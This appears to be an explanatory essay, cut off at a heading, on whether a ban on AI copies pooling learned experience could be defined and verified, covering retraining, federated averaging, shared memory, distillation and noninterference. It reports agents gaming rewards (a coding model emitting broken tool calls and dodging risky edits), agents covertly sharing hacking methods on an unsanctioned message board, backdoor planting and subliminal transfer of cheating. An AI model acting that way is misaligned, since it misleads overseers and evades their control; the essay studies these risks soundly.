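# Can a ban on AI copies learning from each other's experience be defined, verified and kept?

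## What is cross-copy learning, and why might it be forbidden?

Cross-copy learning, or pooling, is any lasting change in how one copy of an AI model behaves that comes from another copy's experience. A copy is one running instance of the model, with its own conversation or task and its own inputs. Companies that sell chatbots and AI agents run many thousands of copies of the same model at once. Two nurses can exchange advice, but neither can transfer a complete skill to the other. Software comes much closer to doing this, and a model whose copies all learn from one another could gather far more experience than any person ever has. Some plans for safer AI rely on systems that stay within the limits of a single human, and these plans seem to need a ban on pooling or something close to it.

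### How a model learns, and when it stops

Everything a model has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large language model) that determine its output for a given input. To set the weights during training, the developer runs the model on a huge body of text and tasks, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After release, servers load the finished weights and use them to answer the public.

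Most released models have not learned from a conversation as it happens. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. A model can still use a correction a user typed five minutes ago, because it rereads the conversation from its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) explains that when the session ends, nothing from it remains for later uses. Some products add a memory feature that brings saved notes about a user into new sessions, but this doesn't change the model's weights either.

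The developer changes the weights by retraining the model, which involves collecting feedback and records of use, then training, testing and releasing a new version. Retraining on these records already carries experience from some copies to others, but with a delay of weeks or months. A cheaper way to change behaviour is an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts a model for one customer or task. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) cites earlier research finding that adapters learn less than full retraining but also forget less. If an adapter learns from one law firm's work and only that firm uses it, the learning stays within the firm.

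Developers have several reasons to freeze a model's weights. One is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns a new task gets worse at old ones. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) gives this as the reason current language models are largely static. A model could also forget its safety training, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes is stored in the same weights as everything else. Another reason is that a released model's benchmark results, security reviews and outside sign-offs all refer to one exact set of weights, as *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out. If the weights change, the model in use is no longer the one that was tested and approved.

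Wilf-Townsend wrote that, as of December 2025, no AI lab had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use. Narrower products had gone further. The coding company Cursor, for example, was updating its Tab model several times a day. Not all research since then has aimed to change models' weights. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that the field largely treats continual learning, meaning learning that goes on while a model is in use, as managing what goes into the context.

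### What copies gain by pooling

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argued in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the abstract of a November 2023 talk, that thousands of identical digital copies can train on thousands of different datasets and then share what they learn by averaging their weight changes. In this process, N copies start with the same weights, w. Each copy computes a weight change from its own data, Δ₁ for the first copy, Δ₂ for the second, and so on. The system then averages these changes and gives every copy the new weights w + (Δ₁ + … + Δ_N)/N, so each copy gains something from the data the others trained on.

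Averaging works because a given weight does the same job in every copy. Brains have no such matching parts. Hinton says the same of analog computers whose learning depends on the quirks of one piece of hardware. A younger machine can learn from an older one only by imitating its outputs, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process". Hinton thinks averaging explains why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. GPT-4 and Gemini, the chatbots named in the abstract, did that learning in training, before release. Pooling after release would apply the same averaging to what copies learn in use.

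Four years earlier, Eric Drexler had given rough estimates of the advantage in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), using self-driving cars as an example. Tesla's central development process draws on the whole fleet's driving and sends improved software back to the cars, which do not learn individually. Drexler reasons that when N copies pool their experience, the time needed to gather a given amount of it scales as 1/N. The computation used for training, divided among the N copies, also scales as 1/N per copy.

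A forty-year career at 2,000 working hours a year adds up to 80,000 hours. Ten thousand copies working in parallel reach that total in 8 hours, and a million copies reach it in a little under five minutes. A $10 million training run costs $1,000 per copy when spread across 10,000 copies, and $10 per copy across a million.

These sums count hours, which are a poor measure of learning when experiences repeat. Suppose a job consists of 1,000 kinds of situation, all equally common, and each copy meets one per hour. Ten thousand copies will together have met practically every kind by the end of the first hour, and the other seven hours will mostly bring repeats. Repeats help sharpen an estimate of what usually works, but the error of an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of independent observations, so ten thousand times as many observations make it a hundred times more precise.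 The fleet's day also lacks experience that the career provides, because no copy has worked for more than eight hours and so none has seen slower changes, such as a client relationship souring over three years.

The 1/N claim holds best for rare events. An event that a person meets once in a career will occur somewhere in a fleet of 10,000 copies about every eight hours.

Experiments also suggest that pooled experience helps little unless a developer organises it. In *Routed Continual Learning*, Philip, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026) at Meta gave models a mixed stream of 398 tasks, including database queries, hands of poker and bank customer service. The models' weights stayed fixed, and later runs received earlier experience as text. With no shared experience, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.130 on average. A single history of all earlier runs raised this only to 0.168. When a router sorted past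 runs into groups and chose a suitable kind of memory for each, the score rose to 0.464. For Opus 5 the three scores were 0.178, 0.169 and 0.401, so the single history did not help. The study did not vary the number of copies, so its results do not test 1/N directly.

### The case for a ban

Human-bounded AI is AI designed so that no system exceeds what one person could learn and do. An early version appears in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018), which surveys the limits of the human intellect and recommends building some of them into machines, for instance by restricting memory and computing power. *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), by the AI company Conjecture, makes a fuller proposal to build systems out of parts that people understand, keep their abilities in a "human-like regime", and ensure that they do not leave it by accident. Part of Conjecture's reasoning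 is that laws and organisations work tolerably well on humans because they rely on unstated assumptions about what humans cannot do. An AI that shared those limits could take a person's place without disrupting those laws and organisations.

Conjecture's proposal sets no rule about copies, so a developer could get around the regime by pooling what copies learn, and a test of any single copy could miss this. Suppose a model learns exactly as fast as a bright graduate. An examiner tests one copy on the day of release and finds nothing beyond human range. The developer then puts 10,000 copies to work in law offices, laboratories and banks, and merges what they learn every night. Within weeks each copy has a breadth of working experience that no person could acquire, even though it learns no faster than before.

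Dwarkesh Patel made nearly this argument to Ilya Sutskever, who leads the company Safe Superintelligence, in a November 2025 podcast interview titled *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. Sutskever had described the system he had in mind as something like a "superintelligent 15-year-old", an eager student that knows little and learns each job by doing it. Patel replied that if copies of one model learned every job in the economy at the same time and then combined what they had learned, the model "functionally becomes superintelligent". This would happen without recursive self-improvement, in which an AI rewrites itself into a better AI, the route that most discussions of runaway AI focus on.

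Sutskever did not dispute the merging. He said broad deployment would probably bring very rapid economic growth, though the pace is hard to predict because the world is large and much of it moves slowly, and regulation might hold growth back. Later in the interview he said it would help if someone could cap the power of the most powerful systems, but he was not sure how. Neither man proposed forbidding the merge. Patel's scenario also assumes a model that learns on the job as well as a human does, and Sutskever's view at the time was that nobody yet knew how to build one.

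A smaller version has already happened with ordinary models. Philip and colleagues recount an OpenAI test of hacking ability in which separate agents set up a message board that nobody had intended and used it to share ways to break into systems. Together, the agents could do more than any one of them could alone. Their weights never changed, so a ban that covered only weights would not have prohibited this.

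The second argument for a ban is that shared learning can spread harmful changes. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel asks what would stop a user from planting a backdoor, a hidden instruction that a later trigger activates, in the shared weights of a model that merges learning across users. Harmful changes could also arise without an attacker. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines a coding assistant that learns from whatever satisfies its users. People who object to a refusal often turn out to have a legitimate purpose, so the assistant gradually refuses less, and its pre-release test results no longer describe it. This is a thought experiment with no measured case behind it. Still, pooling increases how far such damage could reach, because a corrupted copy that learns locally misleads only one customer, while pooling can spread the same lesson to all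 of them.

### The case against a ban

Shared learning spreads corrections as well as faults. Drexler argues that if a developer promptly fixes the cause of each new error, the chance that any given copy in a fleet of N will run into that error is at most about 1/N, because the fix protects the rest after the first copy meets it. Sharing also reduces the need for human supervision. A copy that learned alone and had to ask a person for help with every unfamiliar situation would need an intolerable amount of attention, but a large fleet that shares what it learns needs to ask only once about each situation. Drexler concludes that cars which learned only from their own driving could not compete in performance or safety. Under a strict ban, each of 10,000 cars would have to learn for itself that a ball rolling into the road may have a child behind it.

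Drexler also argues that central learning allows testing. The developer gathers experience from the fleet, trains an upgrade and examines it before sending it out. If thousands of copies each learned separately, they would soon become thousands of different systems, and no one could examine them all. Drexler's later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* keeps this view, saying that a frozen model is stable and that learning can be "collective, auditable, filtered, and factored". The essay seeks safety in bounded tasks and in systems that check one another, and it accepts abilities far above the human level. Someone who shares that outlook has little reason to want an AI's experience to be limited as a human's is.

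The testing argument is a good one for pooling that goes through a checkpoint. It does not apply to a model whose weights absorb lessons from all its users hour by hour, because the public gets each update before any examiner can test it. A developer could screen each lesson before merging it, and the dispute over planted instructions would then depend largely on how well the screening works.

Another objection applies to freezing in general. Fixed systems "either degrade unsafely or require human intervention" as the world changes, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning (the training of systems by reward). This objection is weaker against a ban on pooling, because each copy could still adapt to its own surroundings, though it could not learn from other copies' mistakes.

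### Has anyone proposed one?

A brief search found no published proposal to ban pooling as such, though it did not cover the texts of bills, so one may exist in some legislature. The closest proposals limit training. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, outlines a treaty that would ban large-scale training and restrict research, with an international body to monitor compliance. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a similar regime, in which states prohibit training above a set amount of computation, gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and restrict research that raises general AI capabilities. Existing models could keep running. Copies of those models that shared notes through a common file would do no training, so the computation threshold would not apply to them.

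Wilf-Townsend comes closer to the subject by asking whether regulators could permit some kinds of learning after release and forbid others, but leaves the question open because the answer depended on technology that did not yet exist. Patel, who expects models to update daily from millions of work sessions, thinks it would be a mistake to settle on any safety regime now and would prefer monthly or quarterly inspections of the companies.

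## How does one copy's experience reach the others?

One copy's experience can reach the others by at least six routes. A developer can retrain the model on records of past use, or train it almost continuously on rewards drawn from live use. It can also merge weights that copies have updated separately. Copies can read notes that other copies wrote, and a model can train on text that another model produced. Finally, the developer's staff can read one conversation and then change a prompt, a tool or a training task for all copies.

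### Retraining on records of use

An experiment at Google shows the basic cycle. *How Robots Can Acquire New Skills from Their Shared Experience* (Levine, Lillicrap and Kalakrishnan, 2016) describes a group of robots learning to open a door. Each robot had a copy of a neural network that estimated how good an action would be in a given situation. The software added random noise to the robot's choices, so some attempts went slightly better than before and others slightly worse. Each robot sent a record of its actions and their outcomes to a central server, which trained the network on all the robots' records, including the failures. The robots regularly downloaded the improved network and tried again. They learned to open the door in a few hours.

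In a related test, each robot had a different door, and a person first guided it by hand through the movements. The robots then spent a couple of hours improving one shared network by trial and error, after which the network could open a door with a handle that none of them had encountered. Each robot receives a network changed by the other robots' attempts, not a list of those attempts.

Retraining a language model follows the same steps more slowly. If several users correct a chatbot about the deadline for a tax form, a version released months later may give other users the right date. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that developers blend older training material with the new to limit catastrophic forgetting. They can also start from an existing model rather than from scratch. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company made its coding model Composer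 2 by training Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion weights, on more code and then on coding tasks.

### Reinforcement learning on live use

Cursor has shortened this cycle to about five hours, so it can release four versions in a day. It first trained its Tab model on live use, and by March 2026 it was doing the same with Composer, its model for writing and editing code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens (words and pieces of words) from users' sessions with the current version and converts the users' responses into rewards. It uses the rewards to adjust all the model's weights, then tests whether the new version is significantly worse at anything. If the results are good, the new version goes live, and users' sessions with it provide the data for the next round.

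The speed matters because reinforcement learning works best when the version in training is the same one that produced the sessions. Otherwise the model is learning from a predecessor's mistakes. Even so, the signal is noisy, and Jackson and colleagues report that they need large batches of sessions to make progress. As a result, a habit that pleases or annoys thousands of programmers will change the weights, but one user's unusual discovery will probably have little effect among billions of other tokens.

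Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which compares results from groups of users given different versions. The share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before an answer fell by 10.3%. The post does not give sample sizes, margins of error, or the number of training rounds the figures reflect.

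Live training also taught Composer two ways to game its rewards. The model calls tools to read files or run commands. Cursor's software originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so a broken call on a hard task protected the model from a bad score. Composer began to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and Cursor fixed this by counting such calls as failures. The second problem was harder to see. Composer received no penalty for code it had not written, so it began to ask clarifying questions when an edit would have been risky. Its rate of editing would have fallen steeply if staff had not noticed the trend in their monitoring and changed the reward.

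Composer's growing reluctance to edit is a mild, real-world example of the drift that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagined in a coding assistant. The episode also supports Drexler's case for central learning, because Cursor found the fault and corrected it for everyone.

Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. The training loop would stay the same, and only the choice of sessions would differ. If a company's version learned only from that company's sessions, that would be local learning.

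### Merging weights and adapters

Copies can also train separately and combine the results. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced a method for this at Google called federated averaging. They wanted to improve models on phones, for example those that predict the next word someone will type, without uploading what people had typed. In each round, a server sends the current weights to a random selection of phones. Each phone trains its copy on its own data for a while and returns the result. The server then averages the returned weights, giving more influence to phones with more examples:

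w = (n₁/n)·w₁ + (n₂/n)·w₂ + … + (n_K/n)·w_K

Here w_k is the value a particular weight has reached in copy k, n_k is the number of examples copy k trained on, and n is the total number of examples. Suppose a weight ends at 0.2 in a copy that trained on 100 examples and at 0.6 in a copy that trained on 300. The merged value is (100/400) × 0.2 + (300/400) × 0.6 = 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.5. The server does this for every weight and sends out the merged model for the next round. The simpler average in Hinton's account gives every copy equal influence and would be 0.4 in this example.

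The examples never leave the phones, so a company could truthfully promise not to collect its users' conversations while pooling what its copies learned from them. The server can merge updates without identifying the phones that sent them, and McMahan and colleagues recommend discarding updates after use. The merged weights alone don't show what each copy contributed, since two copies that had both reached 0.5 would have produced the same number.

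Averaging depends on the networks having started from the same weights, as McMahan and colleagues demonstrated with small networks that recognize handwritten digits. They trained two networks on separate sets of 600 images. The average of the two performed badly when they had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, it did much better on the full set of training images than either network alone. Copies of one released model meet this condition because they all start from that model's weights.

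Adapters for the same frozen model also share a starting point, so they are natural candidates for merging. *New LoRA Skills Should Read but Never Write* (2026) cites earlier findings that separately fine-tuned models can often be averaged without losing what each had learned. (LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is the most common type of adapter.) The owners don't have to plan the merger in advance. The method in *LoRAccord* (2026) combines finished adapters that different owners have trained on data they cannot share. In a single round, each owner sends the adapter and statistics that the original model produces from 64 unlabelled inputs. Many adapters are available to merge. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) counts over 1,000 public variants of a single model, Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct.

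These results don't guarantee that a developer could merge thousands of copies that had spent months in different jobs. Patel thinks combining many such copies may be technically harder than updating one user's weights, though he expects developers to solve the problem.

### Shared memory and skill libraries

Changing a model's weights or the text in its context window can change its output. Suppose one copy finds that a supplier's website rejects dates written with slashes, and saves a note about it. When another copy gets a task on the same site, a search program finds the note and adds it to that copy's context. The second copy uses hyphens on its first attempt, although its weights have not changed. If someone deletes the note, the next copy will probably try slashes again. A skill library works the same way, but stores procedures or short programs instead of notes.

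Claude's memory feature stores its notes in a separate database, according to Transformer. The learning is local as long as only one user's copies read that user's notes. Letting other users' copies read them would make it pooling, without any change to the model.

Yamanaka, Miyashita and colleagues (2026), in *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI*, tested shared notes at the memory-chip maker Kioxia. Ten agents worked through 50 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from several documents. Each agent took the questions in a different order, and all ten saved successful attempts and general rules to a common store. Their success rate reached 0.62 after 50 questions each. A single agent with its own store needed 500 questions to reach the same rate.

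The tenfold saving matches Drexler's 1/N estimate, but the experiment's design made such a result likely. The single agent's 500 questions were the same 50 repeated in ten orders. Both stores therefore held results from the same number of attempts at the same questions, and an agent could often look up a success on the question it was answering. The experiment suggests that notes work about equally well whoever wrote them, but it provides little evidence about how much they help with new problems.

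Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a more demanding test in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*. Their system, ShareMem, shares procedures among users but keeps each user's preferences private. In one experiment, they divided recorded web tasks among 20 simulated users so that each test task went to a user who had no earlier experience of the website, while another user did. They compared agents that could read only their own user's store with agents that could also read the shared one. Sharing raised the proportion of correct steps by 2.35 to 4.10 percentage points, depending on the model. With Qwen 3.6-27B, agents got 36.90% of steps right with no memory, 43.06% with their own user's store, and 47.16% with the shared store as well.

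Most of the benefit came from filling gaps in users' own experience. When Hu and colleagues divided the tasks so that users had relevant experience of their own about half the time, the gain fell from 4.10 points to 1.30. The gain disappeared when users' own experience was nearly complete.

The quality of the notes mattered too. The web experiment drew its lessons from human demonstrations. When Hu and colleagues used the agents' own attempts instead, agents with shared memory lost 5.90 points and those with local memory lost 1.53. The extra loss of 4.37 points with shared memory is about as large as the entire gain from sharing. In a test on delivery, shopping and travel tasks, sharing helped agents that learned from their own work, raising the success rate by about 1.8 points on average. The memory stores in that test started empty and accepted only fully successful attempts.

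Agents can also misapply what they read in shared notes. When Hu and colleagues let agents see other users' preferences, the agents sometimes applied them to the wrong person, even though each note was labeled with the user it belonged to and the agents had been told not to use the notes that way.

Patel argues that notes cannot pass on every skill. He imagines a student who tries to play the saxophone for the first time and writes down what she learned. The next student, who has never played either, reads the notes before trying, and then adds some more. Patel thinks that no series of notes would let the hundredth student play well on the first try, because at some point the experience has to go into the brain. The analogy is convincing for skills that a model lacks altogether. But much of what a copy learns at work is information that a note can convey, such as which date format a website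 accepts.

Agents can pool experience through notes without a developer deciding that they should, as OpenAI's agents did when they set up a message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents used it.

### Distillation and synthetic data

In distillation, one model (the student) trains on the outputs of another (the teacher). To spread what a specialised copy has learned, a developer could have it answer thousands of questions in its field, then train the main model on the answers. Text that a model generates for training is called synthetic data. If copies publish text that later ends up in a training set, the same transfer can happen without anyone arranging it.

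A 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues found that a student model can learn things from a teacher's text that the text is not about. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. The researchers instructed a teacher model to love cats, for example, and then asked it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything besides numbers and separators, and trained a student on the rest. The student never saw the instruction about cats, but it became more likely to choose a cat when asked for its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning.

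One proposed explanation is that if the student and teacher started from the same weights, training the student to imitate any of the teacher's outputs tends to move its weights toward the teacher's, so the student can pick up other traits as well. Federated averaging has the same condition of shared starting weights, which copies of one model meet.

Models can pass on skills this way as well as preferences. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to count how often a letter occurs in a list of words. The teacher then answered 11,000 unrelated instructions, from which the researchers had removed anything about counting letters or spelling. A student trained on these answers improved its letter-counting score from 27.3% to 44.1%. The score rose to 59.8% when the researchers confined the adapters in both models to the attention layers, the parts of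 the network that relate words to one another. A control student trained on answers from a model without the special training scored 26.6%.

Dubiński and colleagues found no written instruction that raised the original model to the best student's level. This gives Patel's saxophone argument some experimental support, because the skill passed through training but not, as far as they could tell, through a prompt. In another test, they steered a teacher towards cheating at a chess task and had it generate only number sequences. Students trained on those numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

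Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all the student's weights instead of an adapter. It also depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. In one case, a student named the teacher's favourite animal, the wolf, in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% without it, not far above the original model's 8.9%.

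Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer when they trained all the weights, and between models that started from different weights. They mainly used small models with 160 million weights. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students ended with a stronger preference than any control student, and the median increase among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data, only 19% did, and the median increase was 0.8 points.

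Given these results, subliminal learning is an unreliable way to move a chosen skill from one model to another. But the effect is strongest between copies of the same model, and a copy may still learn a lesson after every mention of it is removed from the training text.

### People who read the logs

The sixth route is through the developer's staff. When Cursor corrected the broken tool calls, for example, people saw what the model was doing in some sessions and changed the reward, which changed every later version. Cursor also describes staff watching Composer 2 during training and adding rewards as problems appeared, such as the model leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments.

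Experience can also reach other copies through tests. Cursor builds its own benchmark from its engineers' real coding sessions, partly because these are messier than public tests. The median task involves changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public benchmarks. Cursor checks each live-trained version of Composer against this benchmark before release, so a difficult bug from one engineer's session can help decide which version everyone gets, even if the model never trains on it.

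The quickest change staff can make is to the system prompt. If support staff notice that a chatbot keeps giving out an old telephone number, they can correct it in every new conversation by adding one line, without any training. But people can read only a small share of the logs, and they pass on only what they notice and can describe.

Some companies now sell tools for this kind of work. Dotson (2026), in *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models*, reported in November that Microsoft's Foundry platform lets a customer's experts rate and comment on records of its agents' work, and uses the comments to improve the agents. Customers can also apply reinforcement learning to supported models with their own data. If the results stay with the customer, the learning is local to that organisation, though it may still pass between copies used by thousands of employees. Automation World's *Deep Learning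 Software Upgrade* (2026) describes a continual learning feature from MVTec that adapts factory cameras' image-recognition models to changing production conditions.

### The routes compared

The speeds below are rough. The five-hour figure comes from Cursor, and the others depend on how often a developer trains, merges or releases.

| Route | What it carries | How fast | Do the weights change? | What record it leaves |
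|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on logs | Facts, habits and skills that recur in many records | Usually weeks or months | Yes | Stored logs, a training set and a new version |
| Reinforcement learning on live use | Behaviour that many users reward | About five hours at Cursor | Yes | Sessions, reward calculations, test results and several versions a day |
| Merging weights or adapters | Whatever the separate copies learned, with some loss | One round of merging, or many | Yes | The merged weights; the separate updates may be gone |
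| Shared memory and skill libraries | Facts, procedures and programs | As soon as another copy can read the entry | No | Readable entries, unless someone edits or deletes them |
| Distillation and synthetic data | Skills and habits, sometimes including unintended ones | The length of a training run | Yes | The teacher's outputs, which may show no sign of the lesson |
| People who read logs | What staff notice and can describe | Minutes for a prompt, weeks for new training tasks | Only if the change affects training | The edited prompt, tool or reward; often no link to the original conversation |

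## Can a rule separate forbidden pooling from retraining, memory and on-the-job learning?

A ban can't simply outlaw some of the six routes, because most of them carry both pooling and kinds of learning that few people would want to stop. Seven cases make a useful test for any proposed wording:

- Every quarter, a developer retrains its model on chats whose users agreed to this.
- A developer updates its model every five hours from live use, as Cursor does.
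- A developer trains an adapter on one customer's work, and only that customer uses it.
- A team of twelve people shares a memory, so each member's copy reads notes that the others' copies wrote.
- An engineer reads some logs, spots a mistake and corrects the system prompt for everyone.
- A developer has its model write practice problems based on past sessions, then trains the next version on them.
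- A copy publishes advice on a website, and the developer later collects the page along with the rest of the web as training text.

The literal definition of pooling covers all seven cases, since even the customer's adapter carries lessons between that customer's copies. A supporter of human-bounded AI would presumably want a narrower definition. Quarterly retraining, five-hourly updates and the practice problems can all give a model more working experience than a person could have, so the ban should stop them. The users' consent matters for privacy but doesn't change how much the model learns. The team's memory and the engineer's correction resemble things people already do at work, and the published advice resembles a manual. The adapter seems harmless if the customer is small. Someone who mainly fears planted backdoors might sort the cases differently, for instance by accepting quarterly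 retraining with thorough tests.

### Forbidding a mechanism

The simplest rule would bar developers from changing a model's weights using records of its use. Engineers would usually know whether they had done this. Singling out weights also makes sense because, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out, someone can delete a harmful document from a memory store, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights.

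This rule stops quarterly retraining and five-hourly updates, but it also stops the customer's adapter. It allows the team's memory, and would do so even for a team of a million. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues sort continual learning by where a system keeps what it has learned: in the current context, in an external store, or in its parameters, which include the weights. They note that a developer can run stores and parameter updates separately for each user or centrally for everyone. An inspector therefore can't tell from a change in the weights whether copies pooled their experience.

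A developer could also respond to the rule by storing lessons in notes, prompts and tools instead of the weights. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes how much such additions can achieve. For example, Google DeepMind's Big Sleep combined a language model with tools such as a code browser and a debugger, and became the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown security flaw. Building such a system takes skill, but once people know the method, it spreads freely. If Patel is right about the saxophone, the rule would still keep copies from sharing some skills, but it would do little to stop them from sharing facts and procedures.

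A ban on "continual learning" by name would be worse. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new versions from the developer and one-off fine-tuning by users from their main definition of the term, because in neither case does the model adapt continuously and by itself. A law that borrowed this definition would exempt quarterly retraining. A company in Cursor's position could then argue that its more than a thousand updates a year are new versions, not continual learning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative sees no natural point at which a continually updated model becomes a new version, so a court would have to choose one.

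### Forbidding a source of data

Another rule would forbid using records of one customer's sessions to change how the model behaves for other customers. It would allow the adapter and the team's memory, because their lessons stay with the customer they came from. It would also prohibit a memory shared among all customers, which a rule about weights would miss.

The rule has to define "use" to cover data derived from the sessions as well as the original text. If it covered only the text, a developer could train a separate scoring program on the sessions, delete them, and then train the next model on simulated tasks scored by that program. The practice problems raise the same issue, since they may not contain a single sentence from a real session.

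It is then hard to say what counts as derived. Cursor's staff rewrote a reward to stop Composer avoiding risky edits, and that reward derived from users' sessions just as a training example does. After one round of retraining on sessions, everything the model writes derives from them in part, and so does any later model that trains on its writing. The rule could cover only what machines derive and exempt what people write, which would allow the engineer's correction. But it would also allow an engineer to read an AI-written summary of a million sessions and type out its recommendations.

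Privacy rules often exempt anonymised data, and a developer might ask for the same exemption here. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, explain that anonymisation often fails to protect people because someone can match the remaining details against another dataset, as happened with Netflix viewing histories and public film ratings. Even perfect anonymisation wouldn't prevent pooling, because a note that a supplier's website rejects dates with slashes is just as helpful without the user's name. Removing material by topic isn't reliable either, as the letter-counting experiment by Dubiński and colleagues showed.

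The published advice is even harder to classify. If the rule exempts public web pages, a developer can have its copies post the day's lessons on a public site every evening and collect them in the morning. Without the exemption, the developer must work out which web pages came from its own copies, including advice that users pasted into forums under their own names. A compromise would exempt public pages unless the developer arranged for copies to publish them. That test depends on the developer's intent, which courts are at least used to judging.

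### Forbidding influence

A rule could concern the effect of data instead of tracing the data itself. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) gave computer security an exact definition for this, called noninterference. It means that changing one party's inputs changes nothing another party can observe.

They describe a machine that several users operate by giving commands. Each command may change the machine's internal state, and the state determines what each user sees. Let w be a history, meaning a sequence of commands, each labelled with the user who gave it. Write wᵤ for what user u sees after that history, and P_G(w) for the same history with every command from group G deleted. Then group G does not interfere with group G′ if, for every possible history w and every user u in G′,

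wᵤ = P_G(w)ᵤ

To apply this to pooling, we treat each copy as a user. Suppose copy A discovers that a supplier's website rejects dates with slashes and saves a note, and copy B later fills in the same form. If B writes the date with hyphens in the full history, but with slashes when the history is rerun without A's part, A has interfered with B. The strict form of the ban would require that no copy ever interfere with another, which Goguen and Meseguer call complete isolation.

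This definition covers weights, notes and tools equally. It also covers the engineer, because Goguen and Meseguer designed it to apply to systems with manual parts. They excluded whatever users learn outside the system, so the definition doesn't cover the published advice unless the rule treats the web as part of the system.

Goguen and Meseguer's machines always respond to the same history in the same way, whereas a language model may answer the same question differently each time. A rule for language models has to compare the probabilities of answers, because comparing only which answers are possible could miss another copy's influence. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) describes a design that allows a system to output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so the design would pass a test that compares only possible outputs.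 But a program that always outputs the secret is a valid way to implement the design. Similarly, almost any answer from a language model has some tiny chance of appearing, so another copy's experience could raise an answer's probability from 1% to 99% without making any new answer possible.

#### Why one record isn't enough

A record of a single run can show a breach of some rules. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a rule that a system may not write to the network after reading from a file. An inspector who finds a file read followed by a network write has found a violation. A rule against updating the weights after reading session logs is of the same kind.

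Noninterference is different because it concerns what would have happened otherwise. If B writes a date with hyphens, no one can tell from its log whether B learned this from A, worked it out or had known it since training. To find out, someone has to compare the actual run with a run without A. Clarkson and Schneider call properties of whole sets of runs hyperproperties, and every information-flow rule they examined is one. Some of them can be checked by self-composition, which combines two instances of a system into a larger one and checks an ordinary property of the combination. *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA* (Lamport and Schneider, 2021) extends this method to a larger class of hyperproperties.

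For a model that trains on live use, the comparison means repeating the training without one copy's sessions. With 10,000 copies, leaving out each in turn would take 10,000 extra training runs per release. Those runs would still test only one of the possible histories that the definition covers.

Developers who build the separation into the system can check it one step at a time instead of comparing pairs of long runs. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) proves that if each step meets certain conditions, the separation holds over any sequence of steps. The main condition is that an action by A must leave everything B can perceive unchanged. A frozen model whose copies keep separate contexts and memories easily meets the conditions, apart from side effects such as one copy's heavy load slowing another's answers. Developers need to compare long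 runs only if they have already allowed some mixing and want to show that it was harmless.

#### What strict separation costs

Taken strictly, noninterference forbids nearly all product improvement. The engineer may not correct the old telephone number in the prompt, because without the logs the prompt would not have changed. The developer may not fix a crash that one user reported, or warn every copy about a new scam that one of them met. Drexler's fleet of cars would lose its shared repairs.

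An experiment by an independent consultant gives a rough idea of the loss in accuracy. O'Hare (2026), in *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule*, writes a published rule for accepting or rejecting items, such as electronic parts for spacecraft, into a small neural network. Each organisation can correct the rule for its own items, but only in a part of the network reserved for it, so its corrections can't change decisions about anyone else's. In a test on synthetic data with 30 records per organisation, these corrections raised accuracy from 91.7% to 96.6%.

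The method did worse where the same correction held for every organisation, because none of them could pass it on. In a separate test, part of the truth was common to all the organisations. Accuracy was 3.1 percentage points higher when the private corrections were placed on top of a network trained on shared records than when they were placed on the published rule. O'Hare notes that the test guaranteed the network some advantage, since the published rule lacked the common part by design. The gap on real work could be very different.

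#### Allowing influence through a gate

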